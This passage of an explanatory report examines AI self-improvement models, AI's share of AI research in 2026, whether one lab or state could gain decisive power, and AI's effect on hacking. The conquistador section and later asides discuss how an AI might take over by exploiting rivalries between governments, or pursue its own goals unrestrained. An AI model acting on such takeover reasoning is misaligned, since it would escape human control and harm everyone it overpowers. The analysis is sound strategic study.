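times as fast as humans could manage alone. As before, σ measures how well plentiful inputs can stand in for scarce ones. The limit is higher than in Jones's calculation because the human researchers can all move to the tasks that AI can't do.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 6 times |
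| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 130,000 times |

Tadepalli's main value is 0.61, which he takes from an economic model of automation, but he treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. At the values in the table, the share of tasks done by humans has to fall to about 5% or less before research can go thousands of times faster. At 0.83, that could happen while humans still do a quarter of the tasks.

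Tadepalli examines how fast the human share is shrinking, whereas most earlier models assumed full automation from the start. Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires two returns to be above 1, but doesn't require the human share to reach zero. The first return is *r*, for efficiency. The second is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles when research input doubles.

He estimates the second return using METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained human. Three doublings would cut the human share to about a sixteenth of what it was. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more chips. His estimate for this return is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so on his figures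 AI is probably automating the remaining human work fast enough.

When he drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the ranges he chose. His model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. The exercise is more useful for showing what to measure, such as efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

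When he models human work, he makes the strong assumption that a task's length decides whether AI can do it. METR's tasks are mostly programming problems with clear scores. Much of what senior researchers do is harder to score, such as choosing which question is worth six months of work or noticing that an odd result matters. If AI stays poor at that kind of judgment, the ability to do longer programming tasks won't remove the bottleneck.

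The usual alternative is to assume that enough weak researchers equal one great one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computing students could then outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He is surely right that this is implausible, although his own model makes the same assumption within each task.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a pattern that many researchers report. An AI agent working to improve an algorithm makes quick gains and then slows down, like a robot that has picked the apples within its reach. A better model can reach higher branches, so progress could come in bursts, each ending when that model's easy gains run out.

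Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect such bursts. First, speeding up one step of training doesn't shorten the others. If training a model takes two steps of 50 computing days each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 days to 50.5. Further work on that step can save at most another half day. Second, some parts of the software are already close to their maximum efficiency. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

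Self-improvement may also fail to carry over to other abilities, as Chalmers pointed out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and much of mathematics. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI improved slowly at, say, running a school. The gains might stay narrow, or they might lead to a more general advance, such as algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

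### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

AI companies publish most of the evidence about their own research, and they have reasons to make it look impressive. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the amount of code each engineer merged per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. But more code needn't mean more discoveries, and across the software industry much more coding has led to only modestly more releases.

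A more relevant test compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This result also comes from Anthropic. It is evidence about judgment, where sceptics expect people to keep their advantage longest, but choosing between options at one point in a project is easier than directing the project.

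In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its research. According to Tadepalli, its staff sorted the company's work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and rated how much of it AI did. The share of this work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings.

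Even if Claude does 26% of the work, that is far from a runaway. By Tadepalli's formula, if Claude did that work instantly, research would go at most 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast, for σ between 0 and 0.61. Claude's help with other tasks could increase the speedup, and the time people spend supervising would reduce it. The rise to 26% is more striking than the level, because a few more increases of that size would leave little work for people.

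OpenAI's figures also rose steeply. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. It is hard to say how large that share had become without knowing where it started.

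Spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure the research that results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But that month, Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

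METR tested AI models against the public record of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model in the least time. The Decoder reports that the programmers had together made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took people roughly 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

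The test was hard for the models because people had already found most of the easy gains. But whether self-improvement continues depends on finding gains under these same conditions, since each round starts from software that the previous round already improved. The result covers only one small model and doesn't rule out large gains elsewhere.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence like this into a single condition. They ask whether a small gain in AI ability leads to an equal or larger gain in the next generation, with no extra people or chips. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

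returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

If returns are 1 and each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to Epoch's index, each point has to make research at least about 15% more productive for AI progress to run away.

They compare two Anthropic models to see how far off this is. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

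The fourfold figure is probably much too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, AI slowed experienced programmers down even though they thought it had sped them up. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point.

However, an average over 16 points would not show any recent rise in the rate. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. It would be 9% if the gain over those eight points was really only twofold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the size of the gain, which nobody outside the laboratories can measure and people inside them have mostly guessed.

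Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger. Epoch's index fits this, since it has kept rising by about 14 or 15 points a year while AI took on more of the research. But the index would show a change late, because a model released in September reflects research from months earlier. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

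Better data would be cheap to collect. The paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone added little progress, computing would be the bottleneck. Laboratories could also publish what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI, or randomly give some teams a better model than others and compare the results.

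Forecasts about self-improvement often answer different questions. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. His forecast is about automation, and progress in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would still slow down if *r* is below 1. In August 2025 METR asked how likely it was that the combined growth rate of computing and algorithms would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 8%.

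## Could one actor get far enough ahead to overturn the balance of power?

AI progress could speed up enormously without letting anyone take over if several companies and countries sped up together. A decisive strategic advantage also requires everyone else to fall behind and stay there. Many people doubt that states would let this happen, because states have often joined forces against one that grew too strong.

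Politicians use the phrase "balance of power" loosely. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the Pentagon's top policy official, Elbridge Colby, said in December that Washington sought "strategic stability" with China but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, which describes a lead for one side. Most scholars who test balance-of-power theory use the phrase to mean rough equality among the strongest states, which is an equilibrium in the strict sense.

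### When rivals fail to stop a conqueror

According to balance-of-power theory, no state ends up dominating a system of many states, because the others see the danger and act against it. They can form alliances, or they can strengthen themselves, often by copying the leader's weapons and methods.

Balance-of-power theory grew out of modern European history, in which coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In 2007 William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six other scholars tested it elsewhere, with eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. If the theory were a general law, most of these systems should have stayed balanced. Instead, *The Balance of Power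 in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) reports that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony, in which one state controls the foreign policy of most others.

One reason is that resistance also protects states that take no part in it. Suppose five neighbours face a rising state. Each neighbour that sends an army spends 3 and adds 2 to the safety of all five, including itself. If all five send armies, each gains 10 and spends 3. But whatever the others do, a neighbour that stays at home saves 3 and loses only 2. Some neighbours do even better by joining the rising state for a share of the spoils. And when several states are strong, nobody can be sure which one to fear, so weakening one may help another to dominate.

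The Chinese state of Qin reorganised its army and government in the mid-fourth century BC, and conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had more than a century of warning. They formed alliances against Qin several times, but Qin broke these up by offering members separate deals. More time would not have helped much unless the rivals had also found a way to act together.

Kaufman and colleagues also discuss what can preserve a balance. New powers may enter from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe, and conquered peoples with strong local loyalties may rebel. No new power can enter from outside today, because the system of states already covers the planet.

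Nexon (2009), in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, reviewed this evidence alongside that of three other books and concluded that it makes the strong versions of the theory untenable. A weak version, in which states feel pressure to balance but don't necessarily achieve it, might still hold. That seems the fairest reading. We can't learn much from the ancient record about how likely world domination is, since every hegemon in it was regional and none faced nuclear weapons. But the record removes the main reason for assuming that a balance will form by itself.

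### A few hundred Spaniards

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, and within about a year they had taken Cusco, the Inca capital.

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small groups have conquered large regions without starting out as powerful as a large country or growing much faster than the rest of the world for a while. The Spaniards had somewhat better technology and more experience of such encounters, and used both to turn local people against each other. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, uses these conquests to challenge a common view of AI takeover, which holds that a group can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined,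 and would need one of those two advantages to get there.

Historians tend to give the Spaniards less of the credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasises disease and divisions among the native peoples, along with steel weapons. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed much of the capital's population, including a new emperor, before the final siege. An epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father too, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed.

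At the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades. The surviving accounts may understate the allies' role because Spaniards wrote most of them. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike.

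Kokotajlo replies that disease can't be the main explanation, because it didn't help Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. This is a fair point about disease, but the Portuguese held ports and sea lanes while large Asian states still ruled the interior. Albuquerque's success shows that a small force can take over a trade network, which is much less than Cortés and Pizarro achieved.

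The conquests are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 similarly armed men inland from the Florida coast, and only four survived. Kokotajlo had warned that he wasn't a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading more history left his overall opinion unchanged.

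His argument still holds if allies mattered as much as the historians say, and in one way it is stronger. As balance-of-power theory predicts, the Tlaxcalans joined forces with the Spaniards against the strongest state they knew, but in doing so they put a stronger one in its place. An AI might likewise gain power because one government or company wanted its help against another, even if nobody involved wanted the AI to win. The role of disease limits the comparison more. The epidemics weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, and more ships kept arriving from Spain, so the Spaniards depended less on those allies every year. An AI whose human partners could still switch it off would be in a weaker position than the Spaniards were.

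### Four years with the only bomb

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Asterisk, *How Long Until Armageddon?*). This was a far larger technical lead than Cortés had, but the United States didn't use it to conquer anyone.

For most of that time it had very few bombs. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives 9 at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 at the end of 1948 and 299 by the summer of 1950. In September 1945, American air force planners had estimated that they would need at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, so the stockpile passed their minimum only around the time the monopoly ended.

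Secrecy made the lead harder to use. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his complaint that hardly anyone outside the Atomic Energy Commission and the top ranks of the military knew. The country also had no clear plan for when or how to use the weapons.

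The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from challenging the United States. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. The Americans and their allies flew in food and coal instead of attacking. Soviet armies were close to Western Europe, and American voters had just come through a world war. Many American leaders would also have been horrified by the idea of killing millions of people to prevent a threat that might never arrive.

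To turn its lead into domination, the United States would have needed hundreds of bombs by about 1947, enough bombers and bases to deliver them, and a government willing to use them or make a believable threat. It would also have needed a way to stop the Soviet Union from rebuilding its weapons programme. Bombing could destroy the factories, but monitoring what was built afterwards would probably have required inspectors or soldiers all over an enormous country.

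The United States also didn't know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, while some scientists expected only a few. A government expecting a twenty-year lead would have little reason to take a terrible risk in the first four years.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a large lead in one technology can fail to become a lead in power. It is less reassuring about AI that could do most kinds of work, because such an AI could help with tasks that bombs couldn't, such as watching for secret weapons programmes, running an occupation or persuading officials to give in. If it could also run on existing chips, the leader wouldn't need years to build a stockpile. American restraint may also have mattered as much as the shortage of bombs, and another government,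 or an AI pursuing its own goals, might not show the same restraint.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was mainly about whether a single project could pull ahead this way. Both expected AI to transform the world. Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up together, as in the earlier growth modes he described, while Yudkowsky thought one project could improve itself until it outgrew everyone else.

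Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations. Companies buy each other's products, hire each other's staff and copy what works. A project that makes 1% of an industry's improvements gets most of its own progress from others, so it would fall behind if it cut itself off. He also thought the gains from later transitions had been shared more widely than those from earlier ones. Other countries could buy or copy British machines, whereas other apes could not acquire a human brain by trade.

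A simple model shows what the two men disagreed about. Suppose a project's own ideas raise its ability by *a* per cent a year, everyone else's ideas raise theirs by *b*, and each side picks up a fraction *f* of what the other discovers. The project then grows by *a* + *fb* and the rest of the world by *b* + *fa*, so the project gains on the world by

(1 − *f*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose a project's own discoveries would make it grow by 10%, the rest of the world's discoveries would make the rest of the world grow by 30%, and each side gets 80% of the benefit of the other's discoveries through copying. The project then grows by 34% and the rest of the world by 38%. To pull ahead, the project has to discover more than everyone else combined, and even then widespread copying keeps the gap small.

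Yudkowsky believed that a project's growth from its own work (*a*) could become enormous, and the share of that growth that spreads to others (*f*) very small. He expected a few deep insights about how to build a mind to matter more than thousands of small ones, and a self-improving AI to apply each new insight to itself at once. Its discoveries might also be useless to AIs with a different design, just as a chimpanzee can't install part of a human brain. If *a* is 60%, everyone else's growth from their own work (*b*) is 30%, and *f* is 0.2 in both directions, the project grows by 66% and everyone else by 42%.

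Since then, Hanson's view on sharing has held up better. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and rival companies built their products on it. Progress has also taken huge amounts of money and hardware, which a small secret project would struggle to obtain. But Yudkowsky was closer to right about how the systems would work. Hanson had been hopeful about Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, while the successful systems learned from data using fairly general methods.

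Sharing could also decline. Leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models than they did in 2017, which lowers *f*. Automated research could raise *a* for whoever has the best model, particularly if they kept that model for their own use.

### What a lead of six months is worth

So far no company has kept a long lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of other companies' models for about a year after its release in March 2023. The record on Epoch's index changed hands at least twice between August 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI held it first with GPT-5, Google took it in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI had it again by September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro scored four points more than GPT-5, which is about three months of progress at 15 points a year.

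Models that anyone can download haven't been far behind. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the best of these open models trailed the overall leader by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

These estimates could understate the true leads. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Rivals sometimes train their own models on the leader's published answers, and they would lose that shortcut if the leader stopped releasing models. Followers can also prepare for the tests, which can make their models look more capable than they are.

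A lead of a few months gives only a modest advantage at today's pace, but it could become much more valuable if progress accelerates. In the simple model of self-improvement used earlier, progress speeds up if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. The table applies this model to two laboratories that have the same number of chips and learn nothing from each other. Both double their software efficiency in the first six months after AI takes over their research, but one starts six months before the other. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as its rival's.

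| Months since the leader started | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 43 | 1.3 | 2 | 11 |
| 49 | 1.2 | 2 | 64 |

The follower is always six months behind, but when *r* is 1.2, the leader makes more progress in each six months than in the last, so the gap grows. By the figures in the previous section, being 64 times as efficient is worth about 27 points on Epoch's index, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate.

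A laboratory's share of the world's AI chips also matters. One with 10% would need software nine times as efficient as its rivals' to match their combined output. At an *r* of 1.2, a laboratory with a six-month lead would reach that level after about three and a half years.

The efficiency of the leader's software would probably reach some limit before the last row of the table, because by then it would be more than half a million times what it was at the start. If both laboratories faced the same limit, the follower would catch up six months after the leader reached it. By then, the leader would have to have turned its temporary advantage into something lasting, such as control of chip factories or of its rivals' computers. A spy who stole the leading model could end the advantage much sooner.

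### Threatening the leader's data centres

Rivals who fear being left behind may act before the leader pulls too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on this threat. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

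If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would fear that it might succeed and gain power over them, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They might therefore spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Because every state would expect such sabotage, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that large AI projects are already vulnerable enough for this kind of deterrence to work. They suggest that states make their threats clear and keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

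The plan avoids one weakness of ordinary balancing, since a single determined rival could carry out the threat without assembling a coalition. But it depends on that rival knowing when to act. A nuclear launch is visible and plainly crosses a line, but nobody has identified a comparable event for AI. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has objected that states would find it hard to observe each other's progress towards superintelligence.

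The evidence on self-improvement strengthens this objection. With a fixed supply of chips, an intelligence explosion could at first look like a slowdown. Even people inside the laboratories can't yet measure it, so foreign spies would have trouble recognising it. Improving algorithms also doesn't require new buildings that a satellite could photograph.

Uncertainty can cause attacks as well as prevent them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's project will let the rival dominate, which it counts as a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 10. If sabotage would work and would bring a loss of 5, including the likely retaliation, the government does better by attacking. At those odds, nine out of ten such attacks would hit projects that would not have led to domination. If the government put the chance at 4%, it would wait, and sometimes that would be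 a mistake.

Supporters can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, and that states could agree on a substitute for the missing threshold. For example, they could demand inspections of any data centre above a certain size, or of any laboratory that had automated most of its research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Such a threshold would be arbitrary and might permit a dangerous project that used few chips, but it would still be safer than leaving each government to guess what would make the other attack. Sabotage may become less effective, though, if AI helps the leader defend its systems or if models run across many hidden sites.

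Deterrence also doesn't settle who would be in control if a bid for dominance succeeded. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, a state could build such a system first and still not gain the advantage.

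### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to threaten each other's AI projects, began talking about AI in 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks during Trump's visit to China in May. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round was held as part of the trade negotiations that September.

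Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

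On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

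Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks mention this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

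Even if perfectly enforced, an agreement of this kind would restrict what the countries do with AI but not how far ahead they could get. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). China has ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy and is trying to build its own, though Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind". China is balancing against the United States by copying the leader to strengthen itself, and the export controls are meant to slow it down.

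The incident channel might still prevent a disaster. If a Chinese AI broke into an American power company by accident, Beijing could say so before Washington mistook it for an attack. Exchanging testing methods could eventually help each government with the harder problem of judging how close the other is to a dangerous system, but only if they share some of the results.

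## Did AI upset the balance between hackers and defenders in 2026?

Attackers and defenders in computer security both gained much better AI during 2026, and several organisations collected figures on what happened.

### What kept attacks in check

Almost every large program contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read private files. Developers fix these flaws with patches, which users have to install. A flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

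Attackers long used only a small share of the flaws in the world's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many flaws went unnoticed for years because finding and exploiting them took expertise that few people had. Many of those experts worked for the defenders. By convention they report a flaw privately and publish the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Users who update promptly are safe before most criminals learn of the flaw.

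The number of zero-days was fairly steady. Google counted 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026). A single attack in 2025 still cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million. Some measures were already getting worse before the most capable hacking models existed. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers exploited 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

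### How quickly AI learned to break in

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks and with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it thought this horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

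Nobody knows by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute had also timed human experts on only just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

A harder test uses a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

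When an attack takes many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn an attacker that almost never finishes into one that often does. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, it finishes all 32 with probability *p*³². That is 3% when *p* is 0.90, 27% when it is 0.96 and 52% when it is 0.98. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models can retry a failed step.

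The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff and no software to block intruders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had also given the model access to the network beforehand. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

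Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic sells Mythos, so outsiders have reason to check its claims about the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' related argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many tests and no catastrophe followed its launch. If the sceptics are right about GPT-5.5, that weakens Anthropic's claim to be special, but defenders appear to face a harder problem, because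 keeping one company's model away from criminals does little good once they can use another.

### Who gains when flaws are easier to find?

Defenders have an advantage in the long run because they can search their code before they release it, when attackers can't see it. Fixing a flaw also stops every attacker from using it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. If developers remove every flaw that the best AI can find, an attacker with the same AI should find nothing.

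That conclusion depends on defenders getting each better model first, because a later model may find flaws that an earlier one missed. Defenders have a real advantage, but they have to keep renewing it as models improve and developers write new code. Some old equipment will also never receive another update.

In the short run, attackers may gain because finding a flaw is quicker than repairing it everywhere. Suppose attackers take an average time *τ* to find a particular flaw, with the same chance of success each day, and that defenders who have just found it need a time *L* to patch it and install the patch. The chance that attackers find it before the repair is complete is

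1 − e^(−*L*/*τ*)

The table uses invented times to show how this works.

| Average time attackers need | Chance they find it first if repair takes 90 days | If repair takes 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 22% | 4% |
| 30 days | 95% | 37% |

The balance between hackers and defenders depends only on the ratio of the time attackers take to find a flaw to the time defenders take to repair it. If AI lets attackers search ten times as fast, defenders who also repair ten times as fast face the same odds as before.

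Publishing a patch can increase the risk to anyone slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Sometimes attackers may not need the patch. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) reports a programmer's account of using AI agents to find a flaw before a patch was public, starting from only a rough idea of what the flaw involved. If that is enough to find a flaw, the custom of keeping flaws secret while volunteers repair them doesn't work.

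Companies on both sides of this argument accept that AI's short-run and long-run effects on security differ. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (April 2026), Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after "a critical window of risk". Anthropic made much the same forecast.

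### Repairs fell behind

By May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the bottleneck had become the human work of confirming that each flaw is real, writing a report, designing a patch and checking that it breaks nothing else. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

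On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 patches, according to a post on the security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic (2026)). Over those 164 days, reports averaged about 21 a day and patches about three. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled to nearly 4,500. At that rate, developers would need almost four years to patch them, even if no new ones were reported.

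Anthropic's models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November, but about 28,000 of them had not reached an outside reviewer or a maintainer. Many will turn out to be trivial or false alarms, but an attacker with a similar model could find some of the real ones before maintainers learn of them.

The dashboard probably misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is much shorter than a four-year queue. But an average of this kind normally covers only the flaws that developers have finished repairing, and at that point they had patched just 75 of the 530 serious ones.

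In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed list. There were 421 patches listed on the dashboard at the time, but only 202 on the detailed list. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The security firms that Anthropic hired judged about 94% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, so the surge in discoveries was genuine, but less alarming than the first headlines suggested.

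Companies repairing their own code did better than open-source projects. Customers of a new Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These companies employ programmers who can change the code themselves, whereas an open-source project may depend on a few people working in their spare time.

### Attacks rose by less than discoveries

Across the industry, the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives these figures from the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025, but they used only about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026.

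That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly number of exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports a smaller rise in zero-days, from an average of eight a month to eleven, with much of it in August, when Google counted 22. Without August, the 2026 average is nine or ten. The August spike could be chance or the start of a worsening trend.

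Google thinks most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers study patches. In one case, an AI agent run by researchers found a flaw in software that companies use for remote access. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of publication, and five more groups did so within a week. The AI found the flaw for the defenders, but customers who hadn't yet installed the patch were worse off.

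VulnCheck's data, which run only to June, are less alarming. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, finds that the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, while the number published rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. However, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate.

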